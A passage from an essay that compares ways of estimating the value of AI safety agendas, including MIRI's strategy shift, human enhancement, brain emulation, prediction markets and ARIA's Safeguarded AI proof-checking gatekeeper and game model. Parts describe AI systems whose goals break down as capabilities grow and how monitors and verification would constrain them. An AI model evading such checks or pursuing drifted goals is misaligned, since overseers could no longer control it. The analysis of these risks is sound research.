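0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.00162,

or 16.2 basis points. The published figure is exactly half of this, so Sempere seems to have multiplied by the initial 50% as well, although the rise of five percentage points already takes it into account.

Sempere then replaced the single numbers with ranges, such as 1% to 30% for AGI before 2030 and 0.1 to 10 percentage points for GovAI's effect, and reported a mean of 52 basis points. Multiplying the means of the published ranges gives about 0.052%, or 5 basis points. A misplaced decimal point would explain the difference. The published estimate with ranges was about six times the simple estimate, but with both corrections it is a third of the simple estimate.

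The conclusion still holds despite the errors. Sempere values a basis point at $100 million to $1 billion, following an estimate by Linch Zhang, so 5 basis points would be worth at least $500 million. That is more than a thousand times the grant, though GovAI needed other money too. The errors also show the method's advantage, because anyone with a calculator can find them, whereas a participant who valued the Oxford grant at 71 out of 100 gave no calculation to check.

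djbinder's estimate for brain emulation has the same advantage. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the gain from investing $100 million hardly depends on when AGI arrives, a question on which people disagree sharply. If it arrives in three years, the money saves about 0.25 months of the work needed to build an emulation afterwards. If it arrives in ten, the saving is 0.3 months. More time lets the field produce more useful work, but it also attracts other funding, so the $100 million becomes a smaller share of the total. People who expect AGI in three years and people who expect it in ten can therefore set their disagreement aside here and argue about the chance of a global halt, which matters far more to the result.

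Because neuroscience sometimes gives AI researchers ideas, the post also estimates how much the same $100 million would speed up AGI. An appendix puts this at roughly a day, which djbinder calls essentially negligible and leaves out of the final sum. But the estimated benefit is also tiny, at 0.03 basis points. If one more year to prepare for AGI would lower the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point, losing a day raises it by about 0.027 basis points, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. If the extra year would lower the risk by a full percentage point, the harm is nine times the benefit. So on djbinder's own figures, the investment could easily have a negative expected value.

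The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project wrote out how the main claims in the wider debate about AI risk depend on one another. This helps compare agendas because several may depend on the same assumption. For example, brain emulation, human enhancement and slow theoretical work would all be more valuable if AI development stopped for twenty years. A funder who estimates each separately might assume that a halt is likely in one estimate and unlikely in another, and this inconsistency would affect the ranking.

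### Researchers as a unit of value

Risk reduction is hard to estimate, so some comparisons use a more familiar unit. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value various goods in extra researchers. One unit was one more technical alignment researcher of typical quality, produced by a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. Alexander kept 50 of the 61 responses and rejected the rest, mostly because respondents had failed a comprehension question.

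One of the goods was $1 million for a sensible grantmaker with good values. The median answer implied that one researcher was worth $125,000. Readers worked out other exchange rates from the medians in the comments, and together these imply the following values:

| Good | Value in extra researchers |
|---|---|
| Typical policy specialist | 0.7 |
| Typical AI journalist | 1.2 |
| Maker of good explanatory videos | 2 |
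| Technical AI academic | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |

A table like this makes a view easy to criticize. It implies that improving the US government's AI policy is worth only about $8.1 million, which one commenter found wildly implausible because the government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Alexander mostly agreed, but pointed out that the best think tanks ask for $2–5 million and seem fairly influential, so $8 million might buy that much improvement. Another commenter thought US policy was so poor that a 5% improvement would be easy, but that depends on what the 5% is a percentage of.

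Reading exchange rates off medians also creates a statistical problem. Suppose three people value X at 1, 10 and 100 researchers, and value Y at 100, 1 and 10. Both medians are 10, so X and Y look equal, but two of the three people think X is worth ten times as much as Y. Geometric means avoid this contradiction. Calculating each person's own ratio and publishing the spread would be even better for a funder comparing two agendas.

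The unit also varies. One commenter thought that even technical researchers who fit the survey's description of "exceptional" might differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. The commenter also noted that adding one person to a MATS class costs only $20,000 to $25,000, while Alexander's rounded value for a researcher is $100,000. This seems to support giving MATS more money, but another reader objected that the last graduate a larger class admits is worse than the typical one. The first commenter replied that mentors choose their own scholars by different criteria, so the last person admitted isn't reliably the worst.

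Alexander compared respondents with policy experience to those with technical experience and found too little difference to be interesting. The estimates don't compare agendas, because their basic unit is a technical researcher whose research topic is unspecified. A theorist of embedded agency and an engineer who writes safety tests each count as one researcher, so the $125,000 figure cannot help a funder choose between them.

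The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried to deal with such differences in its 2023 cost-effectiveness models. They count quality-adjusted research years, which weight each year of work by its quality, and apply relevance multipliers for the subject of the research. Suppose that $1 million buys ten years of ordinary work on either of two topics, with multipliers of 1 and 10. It then buys 10 adjusted years on the first topic and 100 on the second. Such a model can compare a student course with a workshop if both lead to similar research. Between agendas, though, the result depends mostly on the multiplier, which someone has to choose beforehand, so a funder can't use the model to find out whether agent foundations is ten times as relevant as formal verification.

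### The chance of becoming the dominant kind of AI

Longterm Wiki assigns a probability to a whole agenda. Language models wrote the site, and its creator warned that a percentage without a citation might well be a guess by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Its numbers are therefore no evidence about formal methods, but they are worth examining because they have the same form as a careful estimate and look authoritative enough for people to quote.

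*Provable / Guaranteed Safe AI*, a page on the site from January 2026, puts the chance that provably safe systems will be the dominant kind of AI when AI transforms the world at 1–5%. It multiplies three estimates:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The approach is technically feasible by 2035 | 15–30% |
| If feasible, it matches the abilities of other AI | 20–40% |
| If it matches them, developers adopt it | 40–60% |
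| Product | 1.2–7.2% |

The multiplication is correct, and the midpoints give 3.4%. The page then adjusts the product to a central estimate of 3–5%, vaguely citing correlation and unknown unknowns, but its headline estimate is still 1–5%. A funder would need to know which range to use, because an estimate of 5% implies five times as much expected value as an estimate of 1%.

The reasoning behind the first step has a worse fault, which is that it understates how much the tools must improve. According to the page, existing tools can verify some properties of networks with about a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while leading models have about a trillion, and the tools handle networks ten times larger every three years. The page concludes that feasibility by 2035 needs another "3-4 doublings", but a millionfold gap is about 20 doublings. At the stated pace, tools in 2035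 would handle networks of about 5 billion parameters, about 200 times too small, and elsewhere the page estimates that the gap will close only in 2039–2042. On these premises, the probability of feasibility by 2035 should be well below 15%.

The size of the network may be the wrong measure. Under the plan that the page describes, a powerful AI would submit a proof along with its output, and a simple program that people have audited would check the proof, so nobody would have to verify the AI itself. The hard part would be describing the world accurately enough for the proof to mean anything, and the page gives no probability that this would succeed.

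A funder needs to know how much an agenda would reduce risk, which even a careful estimate of its chance of becoming dominant doesn't measure. Provably safe AI could become dominant and still cause a catastrophe if its proofs relied on a wrong model of the world. It could also reduce risk without becoming dominant, for example if power companies used it to run electricity grids or developers added a few verified components to otherwise ordinary systems. Suppose there is a 3% chance that it becomes dominant and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, and a separate 20% chance that it finds only limited use and cuts the risk by 2 points. The expected reduction is 0.6 points from the first possibility and 0.4 from the second, so counting only dominance would miss two fifths of the total. Prediction markets on whether AI turns out well don't measure an agenda's value either, because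 AI could turn out well for many reasons besides that agenda's success.

Dominance also fails as a common scale because most of the other bets could never become the dominant way to build AI. Agent foundations research could improve many kinds of AI, but it isn't a kind of AI itself. An emulated brain might count as one, but djbinder estimates that it would cost far too much to compete with ordinary systems. Embryo editing cannot become a way to build AI, but that has no bearing on whether smarter people would make AI safer.

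## Pessimists who compare technical plans with human enhancement and brain emulation

Some pessimists think it is too early to estimate probabilities of success for most alignment agendas. They expect one technical difficulty to defeat nearly all current plans, so they first ask whether a plan would help with that difficulty if everything in it worked. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote the 2014 agent foundations agenda, asked this of about fifteen plans in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022).

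Soares calls the difficulty the "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point in an AI's development, its abilities will start to work far outside the situations covered in training, while its good behaviour will carry over much less well. He compares this to human evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented birth control. Similarly, an AI that reliably made diamonds in training might do something else once it became capable enough.

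### Three verdicts and two replies

Soares argues that Truthful AI, a proposal by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others, fails the test. If AIs were truthful, people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. But he objects that nobody knows how to keep a powerful AI pursuing any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, through the left turn, and truth is much harder to define than diamond. The plan would therefore help only after somebody had solved the problem he is worried about.

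Cotton-Barratt replied in the comments that truthful AI was never meant to solve the hard part. He thought institutions for keeping AI truthful could leave society better placed to handle alignment, and that the work might attract talented people who would otherwise never think about the subject. He also said he couldn't see the hard part clearly and feared that attacking it too early would miss the point. This defence is reasonable, and it shows a weakness in pass-or-fail marking, which gives no credit to a failed plan for making another plan more likely to succeed.

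Concept extrapolation does slightly better. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman want an AI to detect when its training examples fit more than one goal. In their test, a program learns from labelled pictures of faces in which the expression always matches a word written on the picture. It is then given unlabelled pictures in which they don't match, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written across it. A good program detects that either feature could explain the labels, and can prompt a person to say which one matters. Soares thought this worth building but couldn't see how it would help anyone aim an AI after the left turn. Armstrong replied that years of work had convinced him that the key insights would not come from philosophy or mathematics, which had run their course for now. He thought the next theoretical insights would have to come from practical experiments.

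John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions passes Soares's test because success would solve a large part of the problem. Wentworth suspects that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, so even a very alien mind would share many of ours. If so, researchers might find those concepts inside an AI and aim it at them. Soares doesn't believe Wentworth's key hypothesis and doesn't expect the agenda to succeed.

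In his final count, about three theoretical approaches supported by MIRI address part of the problem, along with natural abstractions and perhaps the most ambitious interpretability work. He thought concept extrapolation and ordinary interpretability might add a little safety if someone else solves the main problem. In his view, at least nine plans assume the difficulty doesn't exist or try to avoid it, including "superbabies", his name for genetically enhanced children. He doubted there was time for them but was happy for people to try.

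Of the four families of bets, agent foundations passes, human enhancement fails, and formal methods and brain emulation are not on the list. One commenter argued for formal methods on the grounds that a proven property might survive the left turn, especially with a further proof that any AI designed by a verified AI would itself be verified. Another claimed to have built an agent that provably won't try to kill everyone if one parameter is high enough, but still eventually reaches at least human-level intelligence. The second commenter admitted that the design is far too slow to run and might need an enormously long training period, but called these computer science problems rather than philosophical ones.

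The verdicts are less solid than their number suggests. Soares wrote most of them as conversations with imaginary versions of the researchers, warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans, and showed few of the dialogues to the researchers themselves. Several of those researchers doubt that a sharp left turn is likely. Others complain that he describes it too vaguely for anyone to check whether a particular proposal would survive it, a serious problem for a funder who wants to apply the test without asking him.

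### How sure a funder must be

A pass-or-fail judgment can still be used to calculate an expected value. In an example with invented figures, a practical agenda has a 20% chance of success if there is no sharp left turn and no chance if there is one, while a theoretical agenda has a 1% chance either way. Success cuts the risk of catastrophe by 60 percentage points in the world with a left turn, where the danger is greater, and by 10 points in the world without one.

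| Probability of a sharp left turn | Practical agenda | Theoretical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 points | 0.2 points |
| 76% | 0.48 points | 0.48 points |
| 90% | 0.2 points | 0.55 points |

On these figures, Soares's pass mark settles which work to fund only for someone who is at least 75% confident that the sharp left turn will happen. Soares evidently is, but many of the people he criticises are not, and they can rationally fund work that falls short of his pass mark.

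An agenda can also pass and still have little chance of success. At the previous decade's rate of progress, Soares expected the MIRI-supported theory to need about a century to yield an understanding of minds sufficient to align them. He was thinking of three to six researchers, and thought that fifty might find a shortcut. In the preceding post, *A central AI alignment problem*, he attributes much of his pessimism to how few people work on the problems he considers central, rather than to a belief that alignment is extraordinarily difficult. If a hundred largely unrelated agendas addressed the left turn, he would begin to like the odds, even while doubting each one. The arithmetic supports this, since a hundred independent agendas with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success, while five give about 5%.

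### MIRI gives up on research as its main hope

Less than two years later, MIRI stopped treating technical research as its best bet. Its January 2024 strategy update puts policy and public communication first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. The reasons were partly political, but MIRI also thought the field's research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. Soares had already written in 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also made some staff think there was less time left. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when AGI would arrive, with a median of nine years away and a mean of 14.6.

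The political response was a pleasant surprise. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in an article that was *Time* magazine's most-read page for a week. The majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking everyone present for their probability of doom.

The update explicitly compares plans. MIRI gives its policy work a very small chance of saving humanity, but rates every other plan it knows of even lower. This ranks the plans by their probability of something like a common success event, since each is supposed to save humanity from extinction, but MIRI doesn't give the probabilities. If policy has a 5% chance and alignment research 4%, a funder should probably support both, but if the chances are 5% and 0.01%, that is a reason to drop research altogether. A donor also can't work out from the ranking where the next million would do the most good.

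Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that the organization should do more technical work of a kind that helps regulators, such as safety standards. A commenter disputed the pessimism itself, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was hopeless. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until special relativity arrived quite suddenly.

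MIRI has kept to the new course. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the goal as stopping frontier development long enough to find "some realistic path forward". Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, report that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists interviews, a television clip and six new governance papers among its recent work.

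MIRI staff may have the numbers that the strategy update lacks. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a potential donor asked which past projects had been major successes, how MIRI could tell, and what this implied about future projects' chances. An employee, speaking personally, replied that when staff tell themselves a project has "an X% chance of working out", they seem to be pretty well calibrated. The employee called the agent foundations team a clear win at the time and the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had led to essentially nothing. But the employee gave no percentages, and outsiders can't check the calibration without a list of past forecasts and results. The employee accepted that some donors would therefore prefer to give elsewhere. MIRI wants the freedom to try odd projects, each with a small chance of success, without fully justifying each one.

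### Enhancement as a use for the time

People who gave "superbabies" a failing grade in 2022 later came to favour human enhancement. According to MIRI's 2024 update, Soares and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather have people enhance their own minds, for example by uploading them (brain emulation), and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people.

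The change makes more sense alongside the change in policy. In 2022, Soares thought global coordination on AI was impossible and enhancement would take too long. Once a long halt seems at least conceivable, there could be time for enhancement. Enhancement also gives governments an easier decision. Officials running a halt would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume building AI, because that depends on judging a technical theory of alignment. Soares thinks emulation and enhancement have clearer criteria for success and far lower risks, and could still provide many of the benefits people want from AI.

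For a funder, this means the value of enhancement work depends on the chance of a halt. If a halt has a 10% chance of happening and enhancement has a 30% chance of solving alignment during one, the chance of both is 3%. Money spent on enhancement alone achieves very little in the 90% of cases without a halt. A funder who is more hopeful about a halt should value work on both more highly.

### Seven standard deviations

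*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2024) compares ways of producing smarter people. Benson-Tilsen wants many people whose problem-solving ability is seven standard deviations above average. About one person in a trillion would reach that level naturally, so probably nobody alive has. He believes people at today's level cannot solve the philosophical problems behind alignment in the few decades available.

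The overview opens with a summary table whose numbers, Benson-Tilsen stresses, are made up. The figures below come from his discussion of each method, and most have some reasoning behind them.

| Method | Figures | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or editing the genes of a future child | About 50 IQ points with existing genetic data; roughly $100,000 and a few months for one way of doing the selection | Resetting the chemical marks on the DNA so that the cell can grow into a healthy baby |
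| Editing genes in adult brains | At most 2 or 3 standard deviations, on optimistic assumptions | Getting the editing tools into enough cells; much of the brain's development is already over |
| Wiring distant brain areas together | Over a million connections needed; current implants have fewer than 10,000 | Electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
| Transplanting neurons | Over 100 million neurons | Risky surgery, and nobody can yet grow high-quality neurons in a dish |

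He strongly prefers the first method. He derives the 50 points from existing genetic scores, which explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is therefore about √0.12, or 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. Repeated selection could raise a future child's genetic score by 10 standard deviations, and a third of that is 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or about 50 points.

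This is less than half of the seven standard deviations Benson-Tilsen wants. About one person in 2,000 is 3.3 standard deviations above the average, so the world already has millions of them. To gain seven from average parents, researchers would need either 21 standard deviations of selection on the score or a score that explains about half of the variation (a correlation of √0.49 = 0.7). Unusually able parents would make up part of the gap. Benson-Tilsen considers the genetic knowledge "already solved well enough", which seems optimistic given his own target.

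He gives no probability for the favoured method in the discussion, saying only "This is the way that will work". In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, a list of projects for a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant round, he makes the weaker claim that the approach is quite likely to work technically. He adds that it could also prevent disease, but that it can help only future children and will be harder to improve by trial and error than engineering methods. A commenter in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence*, a 2023 discussion, also preferred it to treating adults, because an embryo might need only a few hundred edits to one cell, whereas treating an adult would probably mean altering billions of cells.

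The overview compares methods of human enhancement, along with brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen doesn't rate any of these methods against formal methods or agent foundations. He simply states that he is convinced strong enhancement is the only way forward.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement himself, addresses this objection, posting as tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification). The post gives the case for enhancement, and a January 2026 sequel covers why it might hurt.

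He starts by deferring to Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on the subject, but this does little to help a reader decide whether Yudkowsky is right. He then applies the "reversal test". He thinks making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so he concludes that more intelligence probably means less risk. But the first premise is the point in dispute. Anyone who thinks brilliant people are the main reason AI is advancing so quickly could reply that a less intelligent species would be safer, at least from AI.

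Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes require more ideas than bad outcomes do, just as surgery takes far more knowledge than cutting a patient open. People trying to build AGI can also learn from many failures, while those trying to align it may get only one chance and so depend more on working things out in advance. Extra intelligence should therefore help alignment more than it helps AGI development.

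The benefit of enhancement depends heavily on how much more it speeds up alignment than AGI. Suppose that at today's pace AGI is 30 years away and alignment 40. If smarter researchers double the speed of both, AGI arrives in 15 years and alignment in 20, which is still too late. Alignment would have to speed up by a factor of at least about 2.7 to be ready in time. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to expect that alignment would speed up more than AGI but doesn't estimate how much more.

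He also argues that very clever AI researchers might see the danger for themselves, and that a large number of obviously brilliant people warning against AGI would make it harder for the rest to carry on. He concedes that clever people are good at deceiving themselves, and he expects enhancement to help society restrain reckless people only if it is widely available.

The other objection is that enhancement may take too long. A commenter on *New cause area*, a March 2026 post promoting enhancement, points out that a child born today won't do research for 20 to 25 years, by which time AGI may well have arrived. The post argues that speeding up enhancement by ten years would still reduce the risk usefully if the relevant period is 40 or 50 years.

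### Are emulated people safe?

On emulation, the pessimists disagree among themselves. Soares and Yudkowsky treat it as a leading form of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen considers it harder and riskier than the biological methods, because they begin with a working human brain and emulation has to create one from nothing. He gives four reasons:

- Neuroscientists know something about what happens in a neuron within a second, but very little about the processes that take more than five seconds, which thinking depends on.
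- A test of whether a whole emulation works would be extremely expensive, and there is no obvious standard for testing the parts.
- A partial success could be a major advance towards AGI, and an emulation, unlike a brain, can outgrow a skull.
- The result might have distorted values. The deep brain structures most involved in motivation vary more in their physiology than the cortex, so they would take more work to copy accurately, and engineers might fill the gaps with whatever seemed to run.

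The third reason is also the core of the argument that emulation research does net harm, and it applies even if nobody finishes an emulation. The fourth applies even if the project appears to succeed.

Readers of MIRI's 2024 strategy on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how safe a successful emulation would be. One expected uploaded people to be much safer than an AI trained in the usual way, because they would think and act like humans. Another replied that humans are relatively safe only because none of them is vastly more powerful than the rest, and that even the nicest person, if made superintelligent and run for millions of subjective years, might wipe everyone out through an experiment that went wrong.

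The size of this worry depends on the error rate. If an upload has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each subjective year, it has about a 37% chance of avoiding one for a million years. Keeping the total risk over that period below 1% requires an annual rate of about one in a hundred million. The first reader thought that vastly superhuman minds could make such mistakes very rare, and suggested uploading many people and improving them slowly so that none gained too much power. The second reader doubted that anyone could control the uploads for long enough.

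The first reader also made a case for spending on emulation now. If governments agree to a pause that turns out to be short or fragile, an existing research community could use it straight away, while one starting from nothing might waste most of it. The argument fails if the pause is indefinite, since there would then be plenty of time to start. This reader still ranked a moratorium above uploading, and uploading above AI built by machine learning, but did not say how far apart they were. djbinder's calculation puts a figure on emulation, but no comparable figure exists for the alternatives, and emulation dropped out of the 2025 expert survey for lack of ratings.

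### What a market price measures

Yudkowsky included several of these paths in a prediction market on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on what the reason will be if AGI turns out well. The table lists the options closest to the four families, along with some rivals. It shows two sets of prices from between July 2025 and February 2026, the first from when the market had 559 traders and the second from later, when it had 593.

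| Reason for the good outcome | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| The world prevents AGI for long enough to develop enhancement, uploading or something similar | 7% | 3% |
| A long delay and a desperate effort solve alignment first | 5% | 6% |
| A new kind of AI, much easier to align, overtakes deep learning | 9% | 6% |
| AI does the alignment research | 13% | 9% |
| Some fairly simple training method just works | 17% | 19% |
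| AI progresses slowly enough for people to keep up | 8% | 18% |

Formal methods and agent foundations have no option of their own. A success in either might count under the second or third option, depending on whether the work aligned an existing kind of AI or led to a new one. Enhancement and emulation share one option, which also requires worldwide coordination. A separate version of the market, in which traders can bet against options, includes an option for a crash programme of human enhancement without much slowing of AI. Manifold listed that option at 1.1% and a joke option about badly constructed arguments at 1%.

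That joke option stood at 3% in the main market's earlier prices, the same level to which the enhancement and uploading option later fell, which is a reason not to take the small numbers too seriously. Traders also have reason to be careless because the market may not pay out for decades. One trader urged another to sell and bet on something that would resolve sooner. The second trader refused, explaining that the main purpose of these bets was to get information to people who influence research. That trader was betting on the new kind of AI but hoping for something that "isn't actually AI", so the bet might lose on a technicality. In a related market on Manifold, traders put a 29% chance on the question ending without an answer.

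The definition of "okay" also matters, because the outcome must achieve at least 20% of the best future attainable, with no awful fate for people now alive. A commenter on *Manifold*, a LessWrong post about the market, asked why 20% should count and 0.00002% shouldn't, given how much even a tiny share of the universe's resources could do. People could survive and prosper on such a share without any option winning. Yudkowsky warns in the market's description that splitting an outcome into many stories can make it seem more probable. The optimistic technical stories take up several lines of the list, so they have several chances to attract bets.

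Even a perfectly accurate price would not answer a funder's question, because it is the probability that a path gets the credit if things go well. A path can therefore have a high price and a low chance of saving the world. When MIRI published its 2024 strategy, the enhancement and uploading option was leading, and one reader took this to mean that uploading was the most likely way for AGI to go well. Suppose a pessimist gives AGI a 2% chance of going well and would price the option at 50%. That implies a 1% chance that the path saves the world. An optimist who puts the chance of a good outcome at 80% and the price at 3% gives the same path a 2.4% chance.

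The value of funding a path is even further removed. In another example with invented figures, 400 of 1,000 equally likely futures go well if the funder does nothing.

| | AI does the alignment research | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Good futures credited to it | 80 | 20 |
| Price | 20% | 5% |
| Extra good futures from another £10m | 0.1 | 2 |
| Value of the £10m | 0.01 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |

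AI companies already spend heavily on the first path, so another £10m makes little difference there, while the same sum can achieve much more in a small field. The option with a quarter of the price is worth twenty times as much to the funder. Funding can also raise an option's price without making a good future more likely. If the money only brings enhancement forward, so that enhanced researchers solve alignment in ten futures where AI would otherwise have solved it, enhancement gets the credit in 30 of the 400 good futures. Its price rises from 5% to 7.5%, but the number of good futures does not change.

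## ARIA's case for Safeguarded AI

The British public funder ARIA has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which pursues one path to safe AI. It has published its reasoning in unusual detail, including two versions of a programme thesis, a game-theory appendix and an account of why much of the plan changed within two years.

ARIA programmes each have a director, who sets out the case for the work in a thesis. David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, was also the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, opens with ARIA's three criteria for the capability a programme tries to create:

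- It changes people's view of what is possible or valuable.
- It could bring massive social and economic returns.
- It is unlikely to happen without ARIA.

The last criterion is about counterfactual impact and would rule out paying for safety tests that AI companies already run. But all three criteria are pass/fail, so if twenty proposals pass and ARIA can afford five, the criteria don't help it choose. A proposal for whole brain emulation might well pass, since so few people work on it.

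### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple wanted powerful AI to act in the world only after a machine had checked a proof that its actions would very probably be safe. He called the system that enforces this a "gatekeeper". To put an AI in charge of balancing an electricity grid, for example, people would go through five steps:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and its surroundings, with help from AI systems of roughly human ability. People audit every change to this world model.
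2. The people affected decide which outcomes count as harm and how much risk they will accept, and turn this into a formal specification. In Dalrymple's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. Developers train an AI to control the grid, rewarding it for behaviour that is easy to verify. This AI can be far more capable than the people and the AI systems that wrote the model.
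4. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification from every starting condition that the model treats as plausible. It writes the proof out as a certificate.
5. A simple program, which people have formally verified, checks the certificate. The controller goes into service only if the certificate passes.

Once the controller is running, a monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and a more cautious backup controller takes over if verification fails. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

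Dalrymple compares this with two existing methods. In an evaluation, testers ask a model a finite list of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Both methods can reveal a danger but can't rule one out, because the public will write prompts that no tester tried and will link models together in untested ways. This is a good argument that a proof would be more informative than a test, but a funder can't learn from it how likely anyone is to obtain the proof. Dalrymple also doesn't weigh the gatekeeper against interpretability, human enhancement or brain emulation.

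### Three claims to refute

The thesis divides the programme into three technical areas, each meant to prove the sceptics wrong about something.

| Sceptical claim | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|
| Nobody can write down, in formal mathematics, what real-world safety requires of a system | Tools that let experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of, say, power grids or epidemics |
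| Even with a specification, training an AI that provably meets it would not be economically competitive | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety bounds and still outperforms uncertified ones |
| Even if such AIs existed, nobody would use them, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI | An organisation that actually runs one in production |

Dalrymple writes that any one of these demonstrations would be valuable, but that all three together would show "a viable and scalable path to safe transformative AI". Each claim in the table assumes that the sceptics were wrong about the previous one, so the table is structured like a chain of conditional probabilities. He doesn't put a number on any of them. A reader could agree with the whole thesis and give each demonstration a 50% chance, which makes 12.5% for all three, or a 20% chance, which makes 0.8%.

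A small play-money market, *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, at one point stood at 66%. Even an accurate forecast would be weak evidence of whether the programme would achieve its larger aim, because a gatekeeper could be deployed without leading developers adopting the approach.

Dalrymple wanted early applications in areas scientists already understand and can predict, where the difficulty is mostly that "there's just a lot of moving parts". That is sensible for a first demonstration, but success on an electricity grid would be weak evidence that the method could handle an AI that advises a government, since nobody has a reliable mathematical model of politics.

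### How a demonstration might end a race

The most ambitious part of the thesis explains how the research could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Dalrymple wants scientists worldwide to agree that it is feasible to use powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and that such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI. This path would have to take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value along the way. Rival developers or countries might then find it rational to agree to it.

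Appendix B of the thesis supports this with a game between two players, who each choose either safe design or mainstream AI. It uses these inputs:

- Mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophic accident, and safe design has a 0.6% chance.
- If both players make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning the race. A player who alone chooses safe design has a 5% chance.
- Winning with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. Losing to a rival's mainstream AI is worth 0.1, and an accident is worth 0 to everyone.
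- Losing to a safe design costs almost nothing, because the winner would share the benefits.
- Both players discount the future at 5.33% a year, the US interest rate at the time.

Safe design earns less than mainstream AI at first and catches up once the dangerous period is over. If that period lasts *T* years and safe design earns a fraction α₀ of the mainstream value during it, its overall value is

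α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

For a successful programme, Dalrymple assumes 10 years and 16.9%. Then γ¹⁰ is 0.595 and α is 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. The expected payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The 0.51, for example, is a 95% chance of winning times a 50% chance of avoiding an accident (0.475), plus a small amount for the 5% chance that the safe rival wins.

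A player does better with safe design if the rival also chooses it (0.66 against 0.51), but better with mainstream AI if the rival chooses that (0.28 against 0.08). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Whether both players cooperate or both race, neither gains by switching alone. On these payoffs, a player should choose safe design only if the chance that the rival will do so too is above 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.15), or about 57%. A completely successful programme would therefore make an agreement possible, but someone would still have to negotiate it.

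The players would also act on their beliefs, which may be more pessimistic than the truth. Dalrymple's August 2024 revision of *Safeguarded AI* charts the perception at the time as 30 years and 3% of the value. Under the formulas, both players would then be worse off with mutual safe design than in a race, so they would have no reason to cooperate. The chart puts the perception after a successful programme at 13 years and 6%, which makes cooperation barely stable. Against a safe rival, safe design scores 0.53 and mainstream AI 0.50, and each player would need to be about 87% sure that the other would choose safe design. The two headline thresholds are also slightly generous, because at 5% of the value the limit is about 14 years.

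The assumed accident rate matters even more. Dalrymple chose 50% as the "minimally confident" figure, a neutral starting point for someone with no evidence either way. If the players believe the accident risk from mainstream AI is below about 34%, racing is the better choice for them even if the programme succeeds and their rival chooses safety. Dalrymple also tries a discount rate of 1%, which makes the players more patient, and an accident risk of 9% is then enough to sustain cooperation. Developers who put the risk at 10% would therefore keep racing unless they cared far more about the distant future than financial markets do.

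All of these numbers are inputs or thresholds. None is the probability that the programme will meet the conditions, which is the only other figure a funder would need to calculate an expected value. Moving both players from mainstream AI to safe design cuts the accident risk by 49.4 percentage points. Nothing in the thesis helps a reader judge whether spending £59m has a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million chance of achieving that reduction. At one in a thousand, the money buys an expected reduction of 4.9 basis points at £12m each, a few times the price that NunoSempere thinks funders should readily accept. At one in a million, the price is about £12 billion per basis point, well above NunoSempere's central estimate of the most that anyone should pay.

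### AI progress overtakes the plan

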